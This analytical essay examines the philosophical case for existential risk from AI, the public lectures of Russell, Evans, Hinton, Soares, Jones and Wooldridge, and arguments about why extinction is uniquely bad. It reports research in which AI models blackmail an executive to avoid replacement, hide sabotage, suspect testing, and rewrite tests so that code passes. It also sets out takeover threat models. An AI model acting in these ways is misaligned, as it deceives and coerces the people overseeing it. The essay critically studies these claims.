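# Existential risk from AI as argued in public lectures: the philosophical case and its critics

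## What existential risk means and how the public case is put together

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could otherwise achieve. The usual examples are all-out nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and the impact of a large asteroid. A number of philosophers and computer scientists think that advanced artificial intelligence also poses such a risk, and some of them have argued this in public lectures to audiences with no technical training. Their argument (the public case, for short) starts from how much humanity stands to lose and ends with a call to act on AI now. The steps in between are claims about machines and probability, and a listener can accept some of them and reject others.

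### What the term covers

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, which can be one person, a local population, or everyone. Intensity is how severe the harm is. People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to live with it, while a terminal one kills them or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom calls a risk existential only if it is both global and terminal, meaning that the outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

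"Risk" here is judged by what decision-makers know at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, the first that humans created, because the disaster had some probability given what was known then. The term applies however small the probability is, so a speaker who calls AI an existential risk could mean a chance of one in two or one in a million.

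The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, the book that brought the subject to a general readership, defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), Ord explained that humanity's potential is the value of the best futures that human choices could still realistically bring about. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys almost all of that value. Ord uses "humanity" loosely on purpose. If people one day create digital beings that go on to realise one of those best futures, he counts them as heirs and does not consider the handover a catastrophe.

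Both definitions depend on a judgement about which futures are good, and people disagree about that. Bostrom's list of disasters includes "technological arrest", in which humans never reach a much more advanced "posthuman" condition. Someone content for today's world to last another million years won't see that as a disaster.

Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, first tries to avoid the problem by counting only extinction, but finds this definition both too broad and too narrow. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe runs down, and gradual evolution into another species need not be a loss. Some outcomes with survivors also look about as bad as extinction. She then defines an existential catastrophe as any event roughly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This definition picks out terrible events only if premature extinction is terrible,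 which she notes some philosophers dispute.

### Extinction, disempowerment, collapse and recovery

Extinction is the simplest outcome to describe. In Bostrom's AI example, the makers of a superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms humans in nearly all intellectual work, give it a mathematical problem. To solve it, the system turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

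In permanent disempowerment, humans survive but lose control over their future for good. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described this to an audience in Toronto as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would have as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Most speakers who talk about AI "takeover" mean something like this, with or without mass death. But a takeover isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe. Greaves points out that even if AI replaced humans entirely, the result need not qualify, provided the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. The philosophers' definition can therefore differ greatly from what lecture audiences understand by "existential".

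In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but control very little. In one of Greaves's examples, a nuclear war or a pandemic reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced technology never returns. Bostrom suggests that it might not return because earlier generations have already used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, so the survivors would find it harder to develop than their ancestors did.

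Catastrophes from which humanity recovers fall outside the definition, however many people they kill. Ord's example is the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, and perhaps one in ten worldwide, without causing civilisation to collapse. Bostrom also puts a conventional world war in this group, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that this scheme excludes genocide from existential risk by definition. That is true, though Bostrom's grid does mark genocide as terminal for its victims, and he says outright that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. The objection has more force against the ranking of disasters, because once a speaker has singled out one class as the kind that matters for all time, every other kind starts to look small.

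The difference between a recoverable disaster and a permanent one is clear in theory, but people living through a disaster could not be sure which kind it was. Greaves gives the example of a worldwide dictatorship, sustained by AI, that looks certain to last. People living under it might call it an existential catastrophe, but they would be wrong if it fell after fifty years. The claim that an AI disaster would be irreversible is therefore always a forecast, separate from the forecast that the disaster will happen.

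### From philosophy to the lecture hall

Part of the idea's early history took place in public lectures. *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure* (Ord, 2020) traces it to around 1900, when the novelist H. G. Wells lectured on the ways humanity might fail. Nuclear weapons turned the speculation into a political cause, and Bertrand Russell took it up, partly with Albert Einstein. In the early 1980s the journalist Jonathan Schell and the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a nuclear war might destroy the whole human future as well as the people then alive. The point entered academic philosophy in 1984, when Derek Parfit compared a war that kills almost everyone with one that kills everyone. In 1996 John Leslie's book *The End of the World* surveyed the other routes to extinction.

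In 2002, Bostrom added the wider category, which includes collapse and lock-in alongside extinction. His paper also began as a talk. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he describes it as a "beefed-up version" of a presentation at a Foresight gathering. His rough ranking of sudden extinctions at the time put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. Greaves cites his 2013 paper on existential risk for the claim that even a tiny cut in such risks could be worth a great deal.

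By then the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn had founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. On 26 February 2014 they gave its inaugural lecture, which Talks.cam's *Existential Risk* (2014) advertised as free and open to all. Over 300 people came, by the centre's count in CSER (2014). AI was one of several dangers on the programme, and a notice from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute listed it alongside synthetic biology and the tail risks of climate change. The centre had also narrowed the definition of existential risk for the public. The definition on its website, as quoted in *First talk by CSER*, referred to a risk that "threatens the existence of our entire species", which excludes any outcome with survivors.

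Ord wrote *The Precipice* for the same kind of audience, and says he was "ruthless in stripping out the jargon". He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, at about one in six.

Unlike earlier lectures, many of those given since ChatGPT arrived are about AI alone. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and he now hosts a series under his own name. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) announced three consecutive evenings in a Toronto theatre that November, with an online audience. In Forbes Australia, Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) called the lectures a three-year alarm bell. Other organisers have preferred a debate. The University of Michigan's *U-M AI Summit Series* (2026) invited speakers with "sharply different perspectives" to an afternoon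 titled "Will AI End Humanity?". Lesser-known speakers outside universities have also taken up the question. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the notice for a free local talk, the retired physics professor Wolf answers "Probably not all of us."

### The five steps

With the local detail taken out, the public case comes to this:

1. Stakes: human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, would be an immense loss.
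2. Capability: AI may come to exceed human abilities.
3. Conflict: such AI may act against human interests.
4. Probability: the chance that this ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment is not negligible.
5. Action: so we should act now to reduce it.

Judging from the summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), Christiano's three Toronto lectures go roughly from fast gains in capability, through AI models that cheat and manipulate, to the odds of a takeover and what to do about them.

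Speakers usually argue from stakes and probability to action by using expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If 1,000 people live below a dam that has a 1 per cent chance of bursting and killing them all, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10. A repair that halves the chance of a burst saves five lives in expectation, although it most likely saves nobody, because the dam would have held anyway. If all eight billion people alive today lived below the dam, a repair that lowered the chance of disaster by just 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

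That sum leaves out everyone not yet born. Longtermism, which Ord developed with his colleague William MacAskill, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist adds future generations to the people below the dam, which makes the total enormously larger. Ord is wary of resting the case on such numbers. He told the Future of Life Institute that arguments that multiply a tiny chance by 10³⁰ future people always struck him as "a bit like a trick", even though he couldn't point to the faulty step.

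### What fails without each step

The case for worrying about extinction holds even if the stakes are much smaller. Someone who cares only about people now alive still has reason to worry, because extinction would kill eight billion of them. But with smaller stakes, existential risk loses its special priority. Bostrom wrote that it would deserve very serious attention even at a probability of about 1 per cent, "because of how much is at stake". If the stakes were ordinary, a 1 per cent risk would be weighed against other 1 per cent risks, and AI would be one more hazardous technology for regulators to handle.

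Without superior capability, AI might still harm people in many ways, but it could not defeat them. In Bostrom's story of the solar-system computer, the machine annihilates humankind only "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". Without that advantage, somebody would switch it off. The remaining dangers come mainly from people who use AI against other people. Ord, for example, describes a surveillance state in which AI watches every room and reports suspicious behaviour to human officials, which would not require anything smarter than a human.

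A superintelligence could be powerful without being in conflict with people. If it reliably did what they wanted, it might be the best thing that ever happened to them. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and the third step of the argument is in effect that alignment may fail. If it succeeds, the conclusion that AI itself would take control no longer follows. There is still a narrower worry, since Bostrom also imagines a small group of people who control the first superintelligence and choose its goals to suit themselves.

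The second and third steps are only claims that something "may" happen. Without the fourth, the audience has no reason to prefer this coherent story to others. This is why people are interested in p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The figure depends on the earlier steps, and even modest doubts about each one compound. To take invented numbers, someone who gives 50 per cent to superhuman AI this century, 20 per cent to serious conflict if it comes, and 50 per cent to humans permanently losing that conflict ends up at 5 per cent. Quoted figures can also be probabilities of different events. Ord's one in six covers all existential risks, including pandemics and nuclear war, so it is not a p(doom). Christiano's "coin flip", in Wiblin's summary, is the chance of an AI takeover if people built AI as fast as they could, and he hopes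 they won't.

A listener may accept the first four claims and still resist the fifth, because it also requires that something we can do now would lower the risk by enough to justify what we would give up. Ord argues for acting early because an existential catastrophe allows no second try, so people can't learn from it as they learned from plagues and wars. That is a good reason not to wait for the disaster, but it doesn't show which policy to adopt. In 2020 Ord advised against trying to slow technological progress, arguing that the few people who cared about the long-term future would waste their energy and probably alienate everyone else. In 2026 Christiano told his audience that we should probably slow AI down now.

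## How six public lectures present AI as a risk to humanity

Christiano's Toronto lectures covered most of the public case for existential risk from AI, but most lecture audiences hear less of it. In six other lectures and series from 2021 to 2026, the speakers spent far more time on what AI does than on how likely a catastrophe is. Stuart Russell, Owain Evans, Geoffrey Hinton and Nate Soares warned of a danger to humanity, while Matt Jones and Michael Wooldridge wanted their audiences to see AI differently.

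### The speakers and their audiences

In 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, which are broadcast on national radio. According to *Stuart Russell* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research centre he founded, he gave the four lectures around the UK and was the first computer scientist to be the Reith Lecturer.

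Evans directs Truthful AI, a non-profit research group. His Hinton Lectures took place in Toronto on three consecutive days in November 2025 and were livestreamed worldwide. WhatsYourTech.ca (2025) reported that a committee of five AI leaders, including Hinton, chose him as the speaker. Global Risk Institute, the founding sponsor, describes a packed theatre on its page *The Hinton Lectures* (2025). CBC (2026) featured the lectures on its programme *Ideas* the following February.

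Hinton spoke at Hobart Town Hall on 7 January 2026, in what the City of Hobart billed as his only public appearance in Australia (*Will Artificial Intelligence take over?*, 2026). Three weeks later he spoke at a performing arts centre in Kingston, Ontario, as the guest of Queen's University. He often gives versions of this lecture. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) covers one from summer 2025, and *Are we creating alien beings?* (MIT IMES, 2026) describes another, given to a standing-room-only audience in May 2026.

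Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came to hear him at Harvard on 11 March 2026, at an event that Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) advertised with the book's subtitle, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". Soares and his host, the physicist Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after the event. According to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, half of the 89 people who answered both questionnaires worked outside academia, and only four were undergraduates. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, with objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience had the last 13.

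Jones is a professor at Gresham College in London, which has offered free public lectures for over 400 years. His series "AI as Overlord" ran from September 2025 to June 2026. Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford, gave the Royal Society's Faraday Prize Lecture on 18 February 2026. The lecture was free and livestreamed, and the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) shows that the seats sold out.

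### Machines that get better quickly

The warnings start from what machines can do. Russell's first lecture, *The Biggest Event in Human History*, goes furthest back in history. According to BBC Radio 4's outline, he traces ideas about AI to Aristotle, defines the field, and reviews its successes and failures before asking whether the fears familiar from films are well founded.

In the slides for *Lecture 2*, Evans (2025) used maths problems to show how successive models had improved: GPT-2 could solve two-digit addition in 2019, GPT-3 two-digit multiplication in 2020, GPT-4 a school-level question in 2023, and GPT-5 a Mathematical Olympiad problem in 2025. A chart then shows the computer tasks that AI can manage doubling in length every seven months. He concluded that AI could plausibly do month-long tasks by 2031. Progress has since looked faster. METR, an organisation that measures AI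 abilities, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. Evans also told his audience that AI still did badly at work that has many connected steps, needs expertise and takes people weeks.

Hinton takes longer to reach the risks. In his lectures in Hobart and at Queen's, he first explains how a language model handles words. The website Stellar Moments has published unsigned summaries of both, *Geoffrey Hinton: AI and Our Future* (2026) for Hobart and *Geoffrey Hinton: Living with Alien Beings* (2026) for Queen's. The model turns each word into thousands of numerical features and adjusts them to the context. Hinton compares the words to Lego blocks that change shape until they fit together. He thinks this is what it means to understand a sentence, so the models understand language "pretty much the same way we do".

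He then argues that digital minds have an advantage over brains because they can share what they learn directly. Ten thousand copies of one model can each read a different part of the internet and then average the changes in their connection strengths, so that every copy learns what all the others learned. People have to share what they learn through sentences. In Hobart he said that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while two copies of a model can share a billion bits, ten million times as much. At Queen's he put the advantage in the billions, but the argument doesn't depend much on the exact factor.

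It does not follow that a superintelligence is close. Hinton bases his claim that one will arrive within 20 years on what he says nearly all experts believe.

Soares gave no date. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he opened with a story about scientists who breed intelligent razor crabs and plan to put them in charge of factories and weapons. He said people might laugh at first but should worry before the crabs start winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and then he showed headlines about AI systems winning them. The crabs also illustrate his point that AI is grown rather than designed. Developers train an AI without knowing what goes on inside it, and Soares thinks the research that tries to find out is too slow to keep up. Humans went from the savannah to nuclear weapons starting with nothing, he argued,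 and a clever enough AI could rewrite its own code to become cleverer still.

### Why a capable machine might act against people

Russell gives the simplest explanation of the risk. *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a self-described "sketchy" summary on a socialist website, reports his argument that machines have no objectives of their own. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give the machine an objective and leave it to find a method. If they chose the objective carelessly, the machine cannot detect the mistake. Russell dismisses machine consciousness as irrelevant, and it is irrelevant to this argument because a machine can pursue a bad objective without feeling anything.

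Hinton thinks AI could be dangerous even without a badly chosen objective. An agent that can plan will break its goal into smaller ones, and staying switched on and gaining more control help with almost any goal. He expects a superintelligence to work this out quickly. He doesn't think a person standing by the off switch would help, because the machine could talk that person out of using it. At Queen's, he compared this with the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which someone could bring about just by talking.

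As evidence, Hinton and Evans both cited experiments in which an AI resorts to blackmail. In the one Evans presented, by Aengus Lynch and collaborators, the AI reads and writes email for a fictional company. It learns that it will soon be replaced and that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is having an affair. It then threatens to expose him unless he cancels the replacement. The AI describes the plan as highly unethical in its written reasoning, but goes ahead to "preserve my existence".

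Hinton told his Hobart audience that an AI had invented a blackmail plan so that nobody would turn it off. Evans casts doubt on this reading, noting in the slides that the scenario was artificial and that the models also resorted to blackmail when they were not going to be replaced, so self-preservation can't be the whole explanation. An audience that heard only Hinton's version would wrongly take the experiment for a clean demonstration of his theory about smaller goals.

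Evans's own group got a stranger result when it took a well-behaved AI and trained it further on maths answers with subtle mistakes, such as treating an hour as 100 minutes. When a user later said he was bored, the AI suggested mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off poisonous gas. A model trained on insecure computer code said that humans should be eliminated, and chose Hitler and Goebbels as dinner guests. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for the code to use in a security class. That model did not turn malicious. The harm seems to have come from training on examples in which users were given insecure code they hadn't asked for.

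Evans also presented a follow-up by Miles Wang and collaborators, who compared the model's internal activity before and after the extra training. They found a feature that is most active on text about morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original model misbehave, and turning it down made the corrupted models behave better. Even so, Evans said researchers can't predict in general when a model will go wrong.

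This is good evidence that training can go wrong in ways developers don't foresee, but weaker evidence for a takeover. None of these systems could have seized control of anything, and Evans says plainly in his slides that AI systems serve a billion users and mostly behave as intended. In the slides for his third lecture, Evans (2025) shows a model planning to hide sabotage from a user, and another that suspects it is being tested. Hinton goes further and says that the machines are "already faking being fairly stupid" under test, but a model can suspect it is being tested without faking stupidity.

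### What the speakers ask for

Soares makes the most sweeping demand, which is to stop the development of superintelligence, either by shutting down the research or by locking up the computing power it would need. He thinks this is easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, because the chips come from very few suppliers. Under his proposal, people could keep self-driving cars, medical AI and chatbots.

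Hinton, by contrast, compares AI in his lectures to a tiger cub, which is charming now but dangerous once it grows up. The obvious solution is to get rid of the cub, but he says this isn't feasible because AI is too useful in medicine, education and work on climate. Soares would answer that nobody has to give up these uses. The two disagree about whether the benefits of AI can be separated from the danger, and someone who heard only one of them might not realize this is disputed.

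Hinton compares AI to a tiger that will grow up, so he wants to make sure it has no desire to kill anyone. He thinks developers should try to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby, because that is the one case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted at Queen's that the proposal "is not very good". He also wants an international network of institutes that share methods for keeping AI from seeking control, but not methods for making it smarter. He argues that governments would cooperate on this because neither the Chinese Communist Party nor Donald Trump wants to lose power to a machine. Finally, he wants safety to get closer to an equal share of research money, up from the 1 per cent he says it gets now.

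Evans's requests are milder and less detailed. In his slides he calls for international coordination and AI with ethical motives, and he ends on the need for "a mature science of AI alignment". Before the lectures he told WhatsYourTech.ca that the next generation of systems needed some regulation, with independent groups to test them. In BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*, an article paid for by the organiser, he warned readers not to assume that "very smart CEOs" had the answers.

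Russell told his listeners that it was silly to blame corporations for maximising profit when "we're the ones who wrote the rules", and that we should change those rules. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which is on Jones's reading list, Russell proposes a technical remedy in which designers leave a machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has to keep learning from them.

Hardly anyone in these audiences could do any of this alone. The speakers are in effect asking governments, laboratories and funders to act, and asking listeners to take the danger seriously enough to support them.

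### Two lecturers who resist the framing

In *AI Will Be Your Overlord*, the first lecture of the series, Jones (2025) considers the idea of an AI takeover. He lists machine victories at chess and Go alongside the climbing of Everest and the Moon landing, and points out that people have made themselves overlords before, from empires to atomic weapons. He describes two extreme futures, one in which Bostrom's imaginary machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips, and one in which people decline in pampered comfort, as in the film *Wall-E*. But he thinks it "too easy" to get distracted by these, and moves on to deepfakes, energy use and badly paid data workers. He also cites people in Dharavi, a huge informal settlement in Mumbai, who had said that AI made them feel invisible.

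By April, Jones (2026) had an alternative. In *Taming AI*, he compares AI to fire, which Londoners kept using after the Great Fire of 1666 while changing their building materials and regulations. He worries about a driver who becomes a supervisor as the car takes over, and then a passenger. He says AI "won't take control from us", but we will hand it over when we stop noticing. In the last lecture, *Forging Better Futures*, Jones (2026) asks whether the overlord story has itself become a "spell" that hides quieter changes, such as people losing the habit of spending time on a hard question. He wants regulators to treat AI as they treat food or city planning, as part of the surroundings that shape people. Companies might have to disclose what their systems optimise, and designers might leave some of the effort to the user.

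He is closer to the lecturers who warn about AI than his titles suggest. He grants that human feedback teaches an AI only an approximation of what people seem to prefer. The slow handover he describes would also disempower people if it became permanent, even though nobody had seized power. He differs from the other lecturers over how people would lose control, but his argument against a seizure by AI is weak. He says that AI is a form of power and not a rival to us, because human intelligence is embodied and bound up with responsibility. That may be true, but a machine might not need a body or a sense of responsibility to take control.

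Michael Wooldridge barely discusses AI takeover in his college's account of his lecture, Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026). He told several hundred people that systems such as ChatGPT are remarkable and "quite marvellously weird". They work mainly by matching patterns in huge amounts of data, whereas older computing worked out exact answers to well-defined problems. They contradict themselves, revise their beliefs badly in response to new information, and have no awareness of time or the state of the world. He ended by saying that understanding these systems is a central scientific challenge and using them safely is a technological one.

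Evans, like Wooldridge, finds these systems strange. Evans sees this as a reason for alarm about more powerful systems, while Wooldridge takes it as a sign that the machines are far from rational intelligence. Both could be right, because a system that is unreliable now can still become dangerous.

In a radio item after the lecture, RNZ (2026) reported Wooldridge's warning that commercial pressure could lead to a major AI disaster and derail the industry. That would be terrible, but it is the sort of disaster humanity recovers from. In a separate interview, *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*, Bi presents him as arguing that existential risk has crowded out more pressing conversations about AI.

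### Which of the five steps get an argument

In the table below, "argued" means the speaker gave at least one reason or piece of evidence, good or bad. "Asserted" means he stated the step without support. "Unsaid" is the least certain mark, because slides and summaries leave out things a speaker said. A dash means the short descriptions of Russell's lectures don't show which mark applies.

| Speaker | Stakes | Capability | Conflict | Probability | Action | Record |
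|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | — | — | argued | — | — | BBC Radio 4 and a brief summary |
| Evans | unsaid | argued | argued | unsaid | asserted | slides by Evans |
| Hinton | unsaid | argued | argued | unsaid | argued | summaries by Stellar Moments |
| Soares | unsaid | argued | argued | asserted | argued | news report in The Tech |
| Jones | unsaid | asserted, for narrow tasks | argued against, as a takeover | unsaid | argued, for other aims | texts by Jones |
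| Wooldridge | unsaid | argued against, for today's systems | unsaid | unsaid | asserted | report by Hertford College |

The lecturers spend nearly all their time on capability and conflict. Evans devotes most of his second lecture to experiments and covers the loss of human control in one line on one slide, which lists extinction as a possible result. None of the lecturers explains why extinction would be bad. That is probably sensible with a general audience, since few people need persuading that their own death and everyone else's would be a loss. But it means the lecturers hardly mention the value of the whole future, which is the philosophers' special reason for putting existential risk first.

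The lack of probabilities matters more. Evans calls human-level AI "plausible in the next decade", but this is a claim about capability. A listener could leave his lecture, or Hinton's, believing that a takeover was possible without knowing whether the speaker meant one chance in two or one in a thousand. Soares leaves less room for doubt, because he claims in the title of his book that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence, but the title doesn't indicate how likely anyone is to build one.

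Some speakers rely on authority more than others. Queen's University's *Living with Alien Beings* (2026) introduced Hinton to the public as a Nobel Prize winner and one of the "Godfathers of Deep Learning". His record is good reason to trust him on how neural networks learn. It gives less reason to trust a 20-year forecast, or a claim about what a superintelligence would want, since nobody has ever studied one. He also mentions that Barack Obama supports his international network, but this isn't evidence that the network would work.

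Evans's audience needs less trust of this kind because he shows what the models wrote. They still have to trust his selection, because most of the slides show one startling answer but not how often such answers came up. Soares relies on analogies, which anyone can judge without knowing his credentials, though how much they prove is a separate question.

### One passage in full

In The Tech's report, Soares says that evolution gave humans drives that used to lead to reproduction, but people can now use birth control to satisfy them without having children. Likewise, developers train an AI on signals, such as users' approval, that only roughly match what the developers want. A coding agent that has to fix a program so that it passes its tests will sometimes change the tests instead. When told to stop, it apologises, but sometimes does it again and hides it better. More powerful future systems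 might have the same problem. In the extreme case, an AI that has to keep a social network's users happy finds that fake users are easier to please, and "eats the Sun" for the energy to make more of them.

As numbered premises, the passage looks like this:

1. Training gives an AI drives towards proxies, meaning things that roughly went along with what its developers wanted.
2. A creature with such drives may satisfy them in ways that defeat the original purpose, once it has the technology to do so.
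3. AI systems already do this on a small scale.
4. Future systems may have the same kind of drives and far more power.
5. So a future system may satisfy its drives in ways that its developers never wanted.
6. So a future system may kill everyone.

The first five claims fit together fairly well, though the second generalises from a single species. The sixth doesn't follow from them. People who use birth control have not caused any extinctions, and a coding agent that tampers with tests is a nuisance. The argument also needs a premise, roughly that some of the unwanted behaviour would take from humans what they need to live, and that nobody could stop a system that powerful.

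The story about the Sun illustrates this premise but isn't a reason to believe it. Hinton's point about smaller goals would be a reason, because an AI that benefits from more control, whatever its goal, has a motive to take things from people and resist correction. The claim in the title of Soares's book requires a stronger premise, one that holds for every superintelligence anyone might build. Someone who rejects even the weaker premise can accept steps 1 to 5 and expect a long run of badly behaved software that people keep having to fix.

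## Why human extinction is said to be uniquely bad

Soares argues that AI would kill everyone, and he doesn't need to convince an audience that this would be bad. Philosophers who treat existential risk as the top priority need a stronger claim, that extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. Most people don't believe this when they first consider it, and the best-known argument for it depends on a disputed view about people who don't exist yet.

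### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before, and he asks which of the two differences is greater. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", but he expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. They are right if only deaths count, because with eight billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills 80 million more.

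His reason is that far more history could lie ahead than has already passed. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of this possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. After the 99 per cent war, the survivors' descendants could still live out the rest of that history. This assumes that the survivors recover, because if they soon died out or never rebuilt anything, the two wars would be almost equally bad.

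Ord puts this to the public in friendlier terms by comparing humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years, and humanity has existed for 200,000. Some species last much longer, such as the horseshoe crab, which has survived for 450 million years.

Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret the loss of all future happiness. One of them, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, considered the destruction of mankind the greatest conceivable crime. The other group cares little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world. It expects the highest achievements to come in later centuries. Lecturers who talk about "trillions of future lives" are making the utilitarian argument.

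### Bostrom's arithmetic

The numbers for that version come mostly from *Astronomical Waste*, in which Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, the population at any one time would be

10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³.

Suppose each person lives for a century, which is about 3 × 10⁹ seconds. Every second of delay in settling the supercluster then costs about 10²³ ÷ (3 × 10⁹), or 3 × 10¹³ lives, and Bostrom says "over ten trillion" to be safe. His larger estimate replaces bodies with simulated minds. A computer built around a star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run

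10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at once. All this takes for granted technology that nobody has, and in the larger estimate it also takes for granted that a simulated person's life is worth as much as anyone else's. Bostrom says the exact figures don't matter as long as they are huge.

At first sight, the figures are an argument for haste, because a utilitarian who could bring settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. A delay loses only the years it lasts, while extinction loses all of them. If a settled future would last a billion years, then raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point is worth

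0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

of that future. It would therefore be worth waiting ten million years to make humanity one percentage point safer. Bostrom says "over 10 million", since galaxies last for billions of years. The number of people per star has dropped out of the sum, because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction. A much smaller population would give the same answer, provided that the future was very long and its people counted as much as we do.

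For utilitarians, Bostrom reduces this to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" His 2002 paper on existential risks had offered a similar rule of thumb, to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. The rule does not distinguish between an acceptable future and a wonderful one. Beckstead (2023), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objects that Bostrom's reasoning supports anything that improves humanity's long-term prospects, not only risk reduction. That seems right, since by the same arithmetic, making the whole future 1 per cent better would be worth about as much as lowering existential risk by one percentage point.

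The argument also depends on four ethical claims. Beckstead's *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* sets them out and defends them. They are that it matters whether people exist in the future, that additional periods of flourishing do not have diminishing value, that future benefits do not count for less because they are in the future, and that it is right to maximise expected value even in a one-off gamble with a low probability and very high stakes. A listener who rejects any of these may reach a very different conclusion. At a discount rate of just 1 per cent a year, for example, an endless future with a constant population is worth only about as much as one undiscounted century. Bostrom says his conclusion can tolerate some discounting, but only if the rate is slight or settlement comes soon. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* argues that even someone who accepts the enormous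 stakes need not make risk reduction the top priority.

### Reasons that don't depend on counting future people

Extinction would kill everyone now alive. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of six billion people, or 240 billion years of life. He put this loss "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Judged by these deaths alone, extinction would be dreadful but not unique, since a war that killed 99 per cent of people would be 99 per cent as bad.

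Ord adds reasons that concern the past. About a hundred billion people have lived so far, and each generation built on what the last one handed down. In a passage listed in Goodreads' *The Precipice Quotes*, he argues that extinction would end the dreams our ancestors had for us, betray their trust, and leave unmet any duty to pass on what they gave us. Neglecting the risk might therefore "wrong not only the people of the future, but the people of the past". This may persuade people who are unmoved by 10³⁸ simulated minds. But the argument assumes that the dead can be wronged and that they have a claim on us to continue. Our ancestors also hoped for many things that we feel free to abandon, such as the triumph of their religion or dynasty, and Ord would need to explain why survival is different. One possible answer is that almost everything else they hoped for depends on survival.

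*The Precipice* also argues that if there is no other intelligent life, humans may be the only beings anywhere who can understand the universe or act for moral reasons, and their extinction would leave no such beings. Nobody knows whether we are alone, so we don't know how likely it is that this reason applies. The argument also applies less clearly to AI than to an asteroid, because a machine that replaced us might understand the universe better than we do.

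Finally, many of the things people care about depend on those who come after them. Thorstad, summarising Parfit's case, says that after extinction "our projects would be forever incomplete". A researcher who spends her career on a disease she doesn't expect to see cured is counting on others to continue the work, and so, in a way, is anyone who plants an oak or teaches a child a language. If everybody dies, what these people did achieves less than they reasonably expected, which is a loss to people who did exist.

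The last three reasons explain why Parfit's two wars differ in more than the number of deaths, because a few survivors could carry on a tradition or a research project that extinction would end. But these reasons don't provide a number for an expected value calculation. Someone who accepts all of them can think extinction uniquely bad without thinking it trillions of times worse than every other disaster.

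### When there is nobody for whom it is worse

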